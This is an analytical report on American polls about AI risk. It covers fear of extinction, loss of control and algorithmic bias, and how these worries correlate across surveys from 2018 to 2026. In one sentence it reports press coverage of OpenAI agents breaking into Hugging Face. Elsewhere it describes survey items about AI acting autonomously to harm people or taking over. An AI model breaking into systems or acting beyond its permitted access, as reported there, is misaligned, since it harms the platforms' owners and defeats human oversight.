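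Some people who disagreed with the statement may still have seen AI as a danger. The most common reason for disagreeing was that other problems deserved priority, while others doubted that AI could cause extinction at all. Someone who considers AI a real threat but gives nuclear war or poverty higher priority would count as disagreeing here and as "concerned" in a YouGov poll.

### The question YouGov has repeated

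YouGov's repeated question provides the longest record of Americans' fear of extinction. The figures below combine "very" and "somewhat" concerned.

| Survey dates | Sample | Concerned about AI ending the human race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
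| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The late 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs, and New Humanist reports another YouGov result from 2024, 39%. YouGov compared March with June 2025, and the latest national total in the table comes from its full results (YouGov, 2026).

Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, then rose almost to its starting level. The April 2026 poll had a margin of error of 3.8 points after weighting. A difference of more than about 5.4 points between two polls of that precision is unlikely to be due to chance, so both the fall and the rise were probably real. The April 2026 figure is eight points above that of March 2025, so the rise is evident even without the June 2025 sample, which may have been more pessimistic than usual.

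YouGov began asking the question within weeks of the open letter that called for a pause in AI training, when predictions of catastrophe were all over the news. Concern may have faded as news coverage did. But nobody asked the question before ChatGPT appeared, so it is impossible to know whether 46% was a peak or already normal.

Pew Research Center's general measure of concern about AI stayed flat over the same period, even as fear of extinction fell and rose again. Most people who are uneasy about AI in daily life evidently have reasons other than extinction.

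When YouGov asked again in September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned, according to *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In 2023, the shares were 42% and 45%. The national figure had therefore probably risen since 2023, unless moderates had become much less concerned. Much of that increase could have come before September 2026.

Most of the 45% who were concerned in April 2026 were only mildly concerned. Only 18% of respondents were very concerned, the same as in April 2023. Another 38% were not very or not at all concerned, and 18% were not sure.

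### The polls of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later, according to SmarterArticles, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. News organisations around the world covered both events. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading American AI companies to slow down together, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea.

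Public First interviewed people for Politico's poll from 13 to 15 September, five to seven days after the resignation, and Politico published the results on the 16th. The margin of error was 2.2 points. Landymore reports that 22% thought the risk very small or non-existent, compared with the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk.

Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) also reported a figure of 63% that day. The figure almost certainly comes from the Politico poll, because that poll's three categories of concern add up to exactly 63% and the dates match. Other outlets rounded the total to "about two-thirds". The Yahoo survey of October 2025 also had a 63% figure, but it was the share who thought AI was likely to escape human control.

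*Will AI harm humans?*, published by CBS News on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In a poll for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September, YouGov asked how serious AI's risks were in general, not just the risk of extinction. Quinnipiac, which mentioned the recent warnings in its 30 September release, almost certainly interviewed people after Coxon's resignation. CBS probably did too, but this is less certain because 18 September is its publication date, not the date of its interviews.

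Quinnipiac's 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned and the 35% who were somewhat concerned. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The total is high partly because respondents had to accept so little. In the release, the worry is that "future" AI systems "could potentially threaten" human survival. A person can accept that and still think the threat will probably never materialise, or that people would survive it.

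Some coverage exaggerated these results. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) described being "somewhat concerned" as fear, and Landymore's headline described a judgement about the size of a risk as terror. Politico's risk question did not ask about feelings.

### Did the warnings raise the numbers?

The 28-point difference between YouGov's 45% in April and Quinnipiac's 73% in September does not show how much the warnings increased worry. Part of the difference arises because 18% of YouGov's respondents were not sure, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. Leaving out the undecided raises YouGov's figure to 54% and Quinnipiac's to 74%. There is no way to tell how much of the remaining 20 points comes from Quinnipiac's gentler wording, how much from its use of telephone interviews with a random sample instead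 of an online panel, and how much from events between April and September.

Comparing Yahoo's 53% in October 2025 with Politico's 63% has the same problem. The surveys came from different pollsters, and people more readily agree that there is a moderate risk than that disaster is likely. Even a proven rise in September would not be enough to show that Coxon caused it, because his resignation, his colleague's estimate and Amodei's appeal came within days of one another. The press was also reporting on OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

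No two known polls asked the same question about extinction shortly before and shortly after 8 September. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about AI's effects on daily life had barely changed since March, so Americans probably hadn't become more negative about AI in general. They may still have become more afraid of extinction, since someone can find a chatbot useful today and worry about what later AI systems will do.

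But eleven months before Coxon resigned, more than half of the Yahoo sample had already called it likely that AI would destroy humanity, so the September warnings did not create the majority who see a danger. The warnings may have strengthened a view that many people already held, or made them more likely to think of it when an interviewer called.

About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who spoke of the technology killing humanity believed what they were saying, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important, The Express Tribune reports. *Nature*'s editors made a complaint similar to the second view in 2023, but it was still a minority opinion among the public after three years of such criticism.

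No national figure on extinction from October, November or early December 2026 has been found either, so if the September publicity did raise concern, it is unclear whether the effect lasted. YouGov's series gives some reason to doubt that it would, because concern was ten points lower by the end of 2024 than during the excitement of April 2023.

### Machines out of control, or people misusing them

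More Americans worry that humans will lose control of AI than worry about the extreme case, extinction. In the Yahoo survey, 63% thought AI was very or somewhat likely to become too advanced for humans to control, ten points more than thought it likely to destroy humanity. At least a tenth of respondents therefore expected humans to lose control of AI without thinking it likely to destroy humanity.

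Milder versions of the worry are even more common. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 57% of respondents were very concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making" and 23% were somewhat concerned, while only 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race. The 80% total does not measure existential worry, because a decline of oversight can include an insurer letting software reject claims as well as a machine that nobody can switch off. In the same survey, 54% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to become more intelligent than people or said it already had.

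People could also use AI to kill on a vast scale. When Quinnipiac asked respondents in September 2026 which concerned them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% had no opinion.

Brian O'Neill, an associate dean of computing at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. The figures support a slightly weaker claim, that more Americans put misuse first. Respondents had to choose one worry, so someone who was very worried about both, but slightly more about misuse, gave the same answer as someone who thought rogue machines were science fiction. The CBS poll, which did not make people choose, found that most respondents worried about AI acting on its own, so the 33% clearly understates how many people have that worry.

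The 52% are also relevant to the debate about extinction, because misuse of AI could cause it. However, some of them may have been thinking of fraud or deepfakes, since "harm to humanity" is a vague phrase. Quinnipiac's 73% who were concerned about human survival probably include many people who mainly fear what other people might do with AI.

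## How many Americans worry about biased algorithms, and how does bias rank among AI worries?

In August 2024, 55% of American adults were extremely or very concerned about bias in AI's decisions, according to Pew Research Center (2025). All six other worries on Pew's list drew a larger share. Bias ranks similarly in other surveys. Most people consider it serious when asked about it, but they worry more about misinformation, privacy and scams.

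### An early ranking, from 2018

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports a June 2018 survey of 2,000 adults from YouGov's opt-in panel. The survey described 13 problems that AI might cause, including bias. Each person rated five of them, chosen at random, on how likely the problem was to affect large numbers of Americans within ten years and how important it was for tech companies and governments to manage it carefully. About 770 people rated each problem.

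Both researchers worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University. The figures below come from the full results in the Centre's *Appendix B*.

| Problem | Very important to manage | At least 60% likely to affect many Americans within ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data privacy | 64% | 56% |
| Cyberattacks using AI | 62% | 56% |
| Fake and harmful content online | 58% | 58% |
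| Bias in hiring | 57% | 46% |
| AI acting against its users' values | 56% | 46% |
| Bias in criminal justice | 56% | 38% |
| AI failure that kills at least 10% of humanity | 53% | 37% |

The importance figures are close together, and with about 770 answers per problem, a gap of less than about five points could be due to chance. Bias in hiring is seven points behind data privacy, a gap that is unlikely to be chance. It is four points ahead of an AI failure that kills a tenth of humanity, and that gap could be due to chance.

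People rated mass death as no more important than biased hiring. Zhang and Dafoe think respondents took likelihood into account when they judged importance, and so gave lower ratings to disasters they didn't expect. If so, the ratings don't show that people consider biased hiring as bad as the death of hundreds of millions.

The two kinds of bias differ more in their rated likelihood, although courts were already using risk scores such as COMPAS in 2018. The question was whether the problem would affect "large numbers of people", and far more Americans apply for jobs than stand trial, so someone who was sure that courtroom software was biased could still have given a low likelihood.

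The wording may also have held down worry about bias. Both bias questions included a statement that AI could be less biased than humans, followed by a warning that biased data could lead to discrimination. The privacy question included no similar reassurance. (The question about sentencing and parole also mentioned "less biased hiring decisions", apparently by mistake.) Both bias questions also mentioned a lack of transparency, so some people may have been reacting to software that nobody can explain. Privacy was also in the news, because Facebook's chief executive had testified to Congress two months earlier about the leak of users' data to the consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

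### Seven worries, and two groups of people

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the public with people who work on AI, using Pew surveys from 2024. The public survey covered 5,410 adults from Pew's probability panel and had a margin of error of 1.6 points. For the expert survey, the researchers listed authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences, and 1,013 of those living in the United States replied. The researchers could not weight the experts' answers because nobody has reliable figures on the make-up of the whole profession, so the results represent only the experts who replied.

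The table shows the share of each group that was extremely or very concerned about each of seven things. Some totals may be off by a percentage point because they add two rounded figures.

| Concern | Public | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People using AI to impersonate others | 78% | 65% |
| Misuse of personal information | 70% | 59% |
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
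| People not understanding what AI can do | 58% | 52% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |

Bias ranks last among the public's AI worries, but only three points separate the bottom four, and the one-point gap between bias and job loss could easily be chance. Impersonation, the top worry, leads bias by 23 points. Americans were also more likely to be extremely concerned about impersonation (49%) than about bias (29%).

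Only 14% of people were not too concerned or not at all concerned about bias, and another 30% were somewhat concerned.

The same share of experts, 55%, worried about bias, and it ranked fourth among their worries because they worried much less about jobs and human contact. The rank of bias therefore depends as much on worry about the other items on a list as on worry about bias.

Pew left extinction and loss of control off this list. In the same survey, 35% thought it extremely or very likely that AI would "cause major harm to humans" in the next 20 years. That question was about likelihood, not concern, so the figure doesn't belong in the ranking.

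Pew has also asked twice how well the people who design AI take different groups' experiences and views into account. In 2024, 42% thought designers did this at least somewhat well for men and 27% for women, according to Pew's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*. About 40% thought they did so for White adults, and 19% for Black adults. Many Americans evidently suspect that designers consider some groups' views more than others', though about four in ten said they were unsure.

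Between November 2021 and August 2024, the share of Americans who thought AI's designers took Black adults' views into account poorly rose from 32% to 38%. The share rose from 25% to 35% for women's views, from 13% to 20% for White adults' views, and from 11% to 20% for men's views. Because it rose for all four groups, Americans seem to have lost some faith in AI's designers generally, rather than grown more worried about bias in particular.

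### Would AI be fairer than people?

People can worry about biased algorithms and still prefer them to biased managers. In December 2022, Pew asked 11,004 adults about racial and ethnic bias in hiring, and 79% called it a problem, according to The Hill's *Americans Don't Want AI To Decide If They Get A Job*. Pew's *Most Americans say racial bias is a problem in the workplace* reports that among those who did, 53% thought the problem would get better if employers used AI more, 13% thought it would get worse, and 32% expected little change. It also reports that 46% expected AI to improve biased performance reviews and 13% expected it to make them worse.

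The answers about medicine were much the same. In Pew Research Center's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023), 70% of adults called racial and ethnic bias in health care a major or minor problem. Of those, 51% thought that more use of AI in diagnosis and treatment would reduce the bias, and 15% thought it would make it worse. In both medicine and hiring, roughly one in ten adults saw existing bias and expected AI to worsen it. About four times as many saw bias in hiring and expected AI to reduce it.

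Pew also asked people to explain their answers about medicine. Of those who expected bias to lessen, 36% said that AI was more neutral and consistent than people, and another 28% said that it would be blind to things like a patient's race. Among both those who expected bias to get worse and those who expected no change, 28% said that AI reflects human bias or learns from biased data. The optimists and pessimists mostly disagreed about whether software picks up its makers' prejudices, which is also central to researchers' dispute over algorithmic bias.

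Pew asked these questions before general concern about AI jumped in 2023, so the optimism may have faded. But the results are compatible with the 55% who were highly concerned about AI bias in 2024, because the 2024 question was about AI alone, while the earlier ones compared a world with more AI to the one people already know.

Two-thirds of adults told Pew in 2022 that they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. The Hill reports that among the 32% who would, the most common reason was that AI could be more objective and fair. Many of those who would not may have had reasons other than discrimination, since 43% of adults thought AI would be worse than a human at seeing who would work well with colleagues.

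By August 2024, 51% of Americans thought AI would make worse hiring decisions than people whose job it is, and only 11% thought it would make better ones. For parole decisions, the shares were 49% and 10%. These sceptics aren't necessarily all worried about bias, because a person can trust software to ignore an applicant's race and still doubt that it can recognise a good nurse or tell whether a prisoner has changed.

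### Sixteen worries on one scale

Researchers need the same people to rate bias and existential risk on the same scale to find out which worries them more. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes studies and tools about reasoning, did this in October 2025. It recruited 403 people in the United States through Positly, its platform for finding study participants. The participants read about 16 possible concerns, one at a time and in random order, and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned").

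Travis M., in *Study Report*, ranks the concerns by average rating:

1. Misinformation, including deepfakes
2. Scams and manipulation of individuals
3. Authoritarian control
4. Job losses
5. Concentration of power
6. Autonomous weapons
7. Handing more and more control to AI
8. Ideological bias
9. Plagiarism of human work
10. Bias and discrimination
11. Inequality
12. People using AI secretly
13. Superintelligence
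14. Low-quality AI content
15. Relationships with AI
16. AI that suffers

Few of these differences in rank are reliable. Each average has a 95% confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true average. The intervals for the top three concerns are entirely above those for the bottom 12, and the interval for AI suffering is entirely below all the others. So these participants were clearly more worried about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control than about discrimination, and clearly more worried about discrimination than about AI suffering.

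The order in between is much less certain. Discrimination ranked tenth and superintelligence 13th, but that gap might be due to chance, as might discrimination's place behind job losses. Comparing each person's own ratings could reveal smaller differences than comparing the intervals does, because people who rated one concern highly tended to rate the rest highly too.

Even low-ranked items drew some concern, with average ratings above 2 ("somewhat concerned") for every item except AI suffering. Half the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each concern, while the other half also read a longer description with examples. The average rating was only 0.14 points higher among those who read the longer text, a difference that could be due to chance, so the examples probably did little to create the worry.

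The sample is a bigger limitation than the margin of error. All 403 people had signed up for online studies, and 74% claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI. People who spend a lot of time online may see more deepfakes and scams, which could push both up the list. But respondents in Pew's much larger probability sample also put impersonation and inaccurate information well above bias, so the broad pattern is more believable than the exact order.

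Existential risk also has no single place on the list. The one-sentence definition of superintelligence described an AI that surpasses people at everything and might shape civilisation in harmful ways, but only the longer description mentioned the end of life on earth. Existential risk also includes a permanent loss of human control, which is close to the seventh-placed item, handing control to AI. Discrimination ranks between superintelligence and handing control to AI, so the list can be used to argue that Americans care more about existential risk than discrimination, or the reverse, depending on which item is chosen.

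### Discrimination or political slant?

Americans use "bias" for at least two complaints about AI. ProPublica and most researchers use "algorithmic bias" for cases like a hiring program rejecting an applicant because of her race. People who think a chatbot favors one party's views would also call it biased, even if it treats every group of people alike.

Clearer Thinking asked about bias and discrimination separately from ideological bias. It defined the first as AI perpetuating or intensifying society's prejudices, "resulting in unfair treatment of certain groups", and half the participants also read about risk scores in court. Ideological bias meant an AI system reflecting a particular political outlook, by accident or design. One example was Google's image generator, which had drawn some of America's founding fathers as Black, apparently because of an attempt to remove bias. The two concerns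 ranked eighth and tenth, too close together to tell which worried people more.

Many pollsters let respondents decide what "bias" means. Pew asked about "bias in decisions made by AI" without defining it. The word "decisions" suggests loans, jobs and criminal sentences, but someone annoyed by a chatbot's politics could reasonably have answered "extremely concerned". The 55% therefore covers worry about AI bias of every kind, and the answers don't show how many people meant discrimination. Many respondents could have meant political slant, since it seems to worry people about as much as discrimination does.

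In early 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens how concerned they were about technology's effect on discrimination, a narrower term than bias. Seventy percent of Democrats and 44% of Republicans were very or somewhat concerned. Both figures are well below the shares of all respondents who were concerned about misinformation (84%) and privacy (83%), so discrimination again ranks below the usual top worries. But the question covered all technology, so some people may have been thinking of abuse on social media rather than AI.

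### Which warnings move people to act

Many people can share a worry without having much reason to act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which AI warnings were most likely to make Americans sign a petition or contact a representative. They surveyed 1,063 people from online panels on 20 and 21 October 2025 and weighted the answers by age, sex, region, education and 2024 vote.

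The survey tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents respondents from inflating the scores by rating every message highly. But like other rankings, the scores show only how compelling the messages were relative to each other.

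Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, but people picked them as least persuasive less often than those about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk came last overall. In Trippenbach and colleagues' detailed results, it was worst or second-worst in most demographic groups and fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24, although they write in their abstract that it was the weakest in every group.

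Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message could lower the whole theme's result. This happened to mental health, where a message about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt reality did very poorly. Without it, people would have picked mental health messages as best about as often as worst. Existential risk might likewise have done better with different sentences, though the researchers found that the theme mattered more than the style of the message.

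They were also not neutral. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI, and the others work for the communications agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. In their paper, they argue for winning support for AI regulation by talking about everyday harms, and the test supports that strategy. But they believe that AI could cause human extinction, so they had no obvious wish for that theme to fail.

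Americans may worry about existential risk even though it came last in the message test, where jobs came first. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls from several countries in which about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. That is close to the 57% who were concerned about AI's effect on jobs in the Seismic Foundation's own survey of the United States and four European countries in June 2025. Someone may be frightened of extinction but see no point in a petition against it, or may find a short message about it hard to believe.

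Bias was not one of the six themes, so the test cannot show whether warnings about it would affect people. The closest theme, inequality, concerns a widening gap between rich and poor rather than, for example, a program that treats Black defendants unfairly. Before presenting their results, the researchers suggested that stories of AI bias, job disruption and extinction could all seem remote from daily life. They were wrong about jobs and may also be wrong about bias.

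## Are the people who worry about bias the same people who fear catastrophe?

They are mostly the same people. Americans who think AI could endanger humanity are more likely than other Americans to want attention paid to biased algorithms and lost privacy, and the public does not divide into two camps as researchers do. But the link is only moderate. The correlation was 0.49 in the largest survey that asked the same people about both worries, so many people hold one worry without the other.

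### Both worries in one survey

For *Pulse*, Rethink Priorities surveyed 4,890 adults from opt-in panels between July and September 2024. Most of the questions were about charity, and respondents didn't know the subject before starting, so the survey is unlikely to have attracted people with strong views on AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also pays for research on catastrophic risks from AI, funded the survey.

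Respondents said how far they agreed with three statements. One was that advanced AI could become a significant danger to humanity, and that this called for research, regulation or even a pause. Another was that ethical risks, such as biased algorithms and harm to privacy, should get more attention than speculative harms. The last was that people should develop AI as fast as possible for its benefits instead of worrying about its risks.

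| Pair of statements | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Danger to humanity, and ethics over speculative harms | 0.49 |
| Danger to humanity, and faster development | −0.34 |
| Ethics over speculative harms, and faster development | −0.18 |

These are Spearman correlations, which compare the order of people's answers and so don't assume that the steps on the answer scale are equal in size.

The correlation of 0.49 means that people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the other, which Rethink Priorities attributed to "a general appreciation of potential harms from AI development". This is surprising because the ethics statement expresses one side of the dispute between researchers. People who believed that talk of extinction was a distraction should have agreed with it and rejected the danger statement, while those who feared an AI takeover above all should have done the opposite.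 If most Americans held one of these views, the correlation would have been negative.

Both statements combine several ideas, however. The ethics statement combines bias with privacy, which worries more Americans than bias does in most polls, so some people probably agreed with it without caring much about bias. The danger statement combines a belief about AI with support for doing something about it, and a "danger to humanity" need not mean extinction. A person who wants the government to regulate large companies in general could have agreed with both statements for that reason alone.

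Responses to the third statement hint that the two worries are not interchangeable. If the danger and ethics statements had measured the same attitude equally well, agreement with each should have had about the same negative relationship with support for faster development. The relationship was nearly twice as strong for the danger statement. Part of the reason may be that people who want fast development can agree that speculative harms deserve less attention. People can also dislike biased hiring software and still want better AI soon.

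### How much overlap 0.49 implies

If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.49 between worry about danger to humanity and worry about ethical risks means that about two in three of the half of people who worry more about one danger are also in the half who worry more about the other. If the worries were unrelated, the share would be one in two. The share for a correlation r is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians, which gives 0.66 for r = 0.49.

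Two separate polls allow a rough estimate of how many Americans hold both worries. Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 55% were highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions, and YouGov found in April 2026 that 45% were concerned about AI ending the human race. If those two worries also had a correlation of 0.49, about 33% of adults would hold both, 22% only the worry about bias, 12% only the fear of extinction, and 33% neither. So even with a moderate correlation, about a third of adults would hold just one of the worries. With no correlation, 25% would hold both. The estimate is only rough because the polls took place in different years and set different thresholds for concern.

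Some of that mismatch is probably noise. A person who agrees with a statement on Monday may be neutral about it on Friday, and this kind of wavering makes two attitudes look less closely related than they are. Statisticians describe the effect with a formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of question 1 × reliability of question 2)

Reliability here means how closely people's answers to a question would match if they answered it twice without changing their minds. Rethink Priorities did not ask its respondents twice, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center panel's two answers about AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64, which gives a rough guide. If both Pulse statements were that reliable, the true correlation between the worries would be 0.49/0.64, or about 0.77. Almost four in five people who worry more than average about one danger would then worry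 more than average about the other.

That figure is only an illustration. Correlations for Annenberg's other repeated questions ranged from 0.55, which would give a corrected figure of 0.89, to 0.66, which would give 0.74. Some of Annenberg's panel must also have really changed their minds in four months, so 0.64 may understate the question's reliability, which would make the correction too large. The formula also assumes that errors in the two answers are unrelated, which is wrong if some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given.

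Answers on this subject are likely to be noisy. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023), who also worked on the Pulse surveys, warned after an earlier poll that AI risk was probably new to most respondents and that pollsters had more work to do to be sure of measuring "meaningful attitudes, rather than pseudo-opinions". Even so, the answers in their 2023 poll were far from random. People who expected AI to do harm, who worried about it in daily life or who thought extinction within 50 years more likely were more inclined to support a pause in AI research.

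### What happened without the comparison

The 2024 ethics statement made people rank one kind of harm above another. Someone very worried about both could have disagreed with it and so appeared not to care about bias.

Rethink Priorities tested this with a split ballot in its next wave, between February and April 2025. Of the 2,818 people who were shown the AI statements, about half saw the ethics statement with the comparison, as before, and the rest saw a version that only expressed concern about issues such as algorithmic bias and privacy violations. Everyone also rated the danger statement.

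| Statement | Average agreement, from −3 to 3 |
| --- | --- |
| Ethics, without the comparison | 1.4 |
| AI poses a significant danger | 1.2 |
| Ethics over speculative harms | 1.0 |
| Faster development | −0.3 |

Agreement with the ethics statement was 0.4 points higher without the comparison. With about 1,400 people in each half of the sample, a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. The danger statement ranked above the version with the comparison and below the version without it, so a few words could have changed a headline about which danger Americans take more seriously.

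The change in the correlation is better evidence than the higher average that the two worries go together. The average could have risen just because the plain version is easier to agree with, since anyone who thinks bias deserves more attention than speculative harms presumably thinks bias is a concern. Answers to the plain version were also more closely related to the danger statement than answers to the comparison were, as one would expect if the comparison had led some people who feared both dangers to agree less. The 0.49 from 2024 came from the version with the comparison, so it probably understates how closely the worries are related.

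Daily worry about AI also correlated positively with agreement with every risk statement, and support for faster development correlated negatively. Rethink Priorities suspects that most people have a general tendency to be concerned about AI, whereas advocates who specialise in one danger have sometimes disparaged each other's work. Advocates have to choose which problem to spend a career on, while survey respondents can quickly agree with statements about both bias and catastrophe.

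### One general worry or two?

The same pattern appears across the 16 worries that 403 Americans rated for Clearer Thinking. Travis M. reports that all 120 correlations between pairs of worries were positive, with an average of 0.48.

Each of the 120 correlations was statistically significant, with a probability below 0.002 of arising by chance if the two concerns were unrelated. Among 403 people, only a correlation of about 0.15 or more passes that test. Worries about discrimination and superintelligence were therefore at least weakly correlated in this sample. The average correlation is a poor guide to how strongly, because it covers pairs as different as deepfakes and AI romance.

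Travis M. also ran a factor analysis and found that one dominant factor accounted for about 50% of the variation in the answers. This is not separate confirmation that Americans have a single overall level of worry about AI, because it nearly follows from the average correlation between questions. If every pair among k questions has the same correlation r, the main factor accounts for (1 + (k − 1) × r)/k of the variation. For 16 questions and a correlation of 0.48, that is (1 + 15 × 0.48)/16, or 0.51.

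Another survey of Americans implies almost the same average correlation. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) combined answers about eight concerns into one scale with an alpha of 0.87. The concerns included losing a job to AI and being tricked out of personal information by AI-generated phone calls. Alpha measures how consistently a set of questions works as a single scale, and it rises with both the number of questions and the correlations between them. For eight questions, an average correlation of about 0.46 is enough to produce an alpha of 0.87.

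The factor analysis by Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, seems to contradict this, because it separated existential risks from immediate ones.

The same people's answers can show both a general worry about AI and a distinction between present harms and catastrophe. Consider a hypothetical survey with two questions about present harms (bias and misinformation) and two about catastrophe (extinction and loss of control), where the correlation is 0.70 within each pair and 0.45 between any present harm and any catastrophe. One general factor would account for 65% of the variation, but it would not explain why answers about bias are more strongly correlated with answers about misinformation than with answers about extinction. Two factors would explain this, and the correlation between them would be 0.45/0.70, or 0.64. A person's answer about bias would help predict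 their answer about extinction, but it would predict their answer about misinformation better.

A separate fear of catastrophe was also unlikely to show up with Clearer Thinking's list, because factor analysis needs several questions on a subject to pick it out, and only two of the 16 concerns, superintelligence and handing control to AI, were close to existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi, who studied this contrast specifically, asked people what AI was likely to cause and how serious it would be. People may distinguish more between risks when they judge what will happen than when they report how concerned they are.

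A survey from October 2023 fits the view that worry about bias and worry about extinction are related but separate. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey, in which 396 registered voters used sliders to rate how likely 18 AI risks were within a decade or two and how large an impact each would have. The risks included "Bias & Discrimination" and "Extinction". The researchers then looked for clusters of risks whose ratings had correlations above 0.5.

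Voters' ratings of extinction clustered with their ratings of other catastrophes. Those who expected a large impact from an AI takeover of government tended to say the same about the collapse of civilisation (a correlation of 0.74) and human extinction (0.66). When rating likelihood, voters also linked catastrophes with conflict between countries and with a financial meltdown. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't describe bias as clustering with extinction, which suggests that the correlation between the two was 0.5 or less and would be consistent with the 0.49 in Pulse. The researchers filled in missing answers with the average for each question, which would have lowered the correlations slightly.

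But that survey's bias question was a poor measure of bias. Respondents rated how likely biased AI was to cause big increases in "discrimination and social or income inequality", and the question about impact mentioned only inequality. A voter worried about billionaires and one worried about racist hiring software would have moved the sliders the same way. The survey is also not fully independent of Pulse, because three of the survey's nine authors, including Elsey and Moss, worked at Rethink Priorities.

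### Do some people just agree with everything?

Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with any statement, could have produced some of the 0.49. Some of the Pulse respondents were certainly too ready to say yes. Rethink Priorities estimated that 8% of adults would claim to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term it had made up. It tried to remove careless respondents, and kept 4,890 of the 8,034 people who began the 2024 survey. It dropped those who left early, failed attention checks, appeared to be bots or duplicates, or repeatedly claimed to recognise invented names.

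The statement about faster development is a better test. Anyone who agreed with everything would have agreed with that too, so acquiescence pushes all three correlations in the table upwards, yet two of them were negative. Most people must have read the statements and noticed that the third expressed the opposite attitude to the other two.

The 0.49 could still be somewhat inflated. Suppose the tendency to agree accounted for a share c of the variation in answers to each statement. Without it, an observed correlation r would become (r − c)/(1 − c). If c were 15%, the correlation between danger and ethics would fall from 0.49 to 0.40, and the correlations with faster development would become −0.58 and −0.39. So even a fairly strong tendency to agree would leave most of the link between danger and ethics in place, and worried people's opposition to faster development would be stronger than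 it appears in the raw figures.

Clearer Thinking used a rating scale instead of agree-or-disagree questions, but some people habitually choose high numbers and others low ones, which has much the same effect as habitually agreeing or disagreeing. All 16 items asked about something worrying, so none could expose this habit as the faster-development statement could. One in ten Americans told YouGov they were concerned about all nine threats to humanity, including aliens, which shows that the problem is real. The average correlation of 0.48 in Clearer Thinking's survey is therefore weaker evidence than the similar figure from Pulse.

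### Groups that differ in how much they worry

A correlation could hide a small group with an unusual pattern, such as people who are alarmed about bias and indifferent to everything else. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) looked for such groups. They are civil engineers at Texas State University who wanted to know how opinions of AI relate to opinions about road safety. They analyzed 5,255 people from the probability sample of Pew's August 2024 survey, in which 55% were highly concerned about bias.

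They first measured how closely the answers to each pair of questions were associated, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Concern about bias had a V of 0.41 with concern about inaccurate information, 0.40 with concern about misuse of personal information, and 0.33 or 0.34 with concerns about impersonation, job loss and loss of human connection. Its association with whether people thought the government had regulated AI enough was much weaker, at 0.09. V is calculated differently from a correlation, so these numbers aren't directly comparable to the 0.49 from Pulse.

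The engineers then used latent class analysis, which assumes that each person belongs to one of several hidden groups and that each group has its own probability of giving each answer. A computer searches for the group sizes and probabilities that best fit the answers. Rafe and colleagues settled on four groups and named them.

| Group | Share of adults | Typical answers about the six AI concerns |
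| --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" about all six |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | The highest level of concern |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" about all six |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Spread out, with around half not too concerned or not at all concerned |

The groups differ mainly in how worried their members are. No group worries about bias but not the other risks, or about every risk except bias. Any Americans with such views are too few or too varied to form their own group.

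The choice of four groups was partly a matter of judgement. The statistical fit kept improving up to seven groups, the largest number that Rafe and colleagues tried. They chose four because the improvement was slowing and, with five, one group would have held just 1.5% of the sample. Latent class analysis also tends to divide a smooth range of opinion into levels, so there may be no natural boundary between a Concerned Pragmatist and someone in Extreme Alarm.

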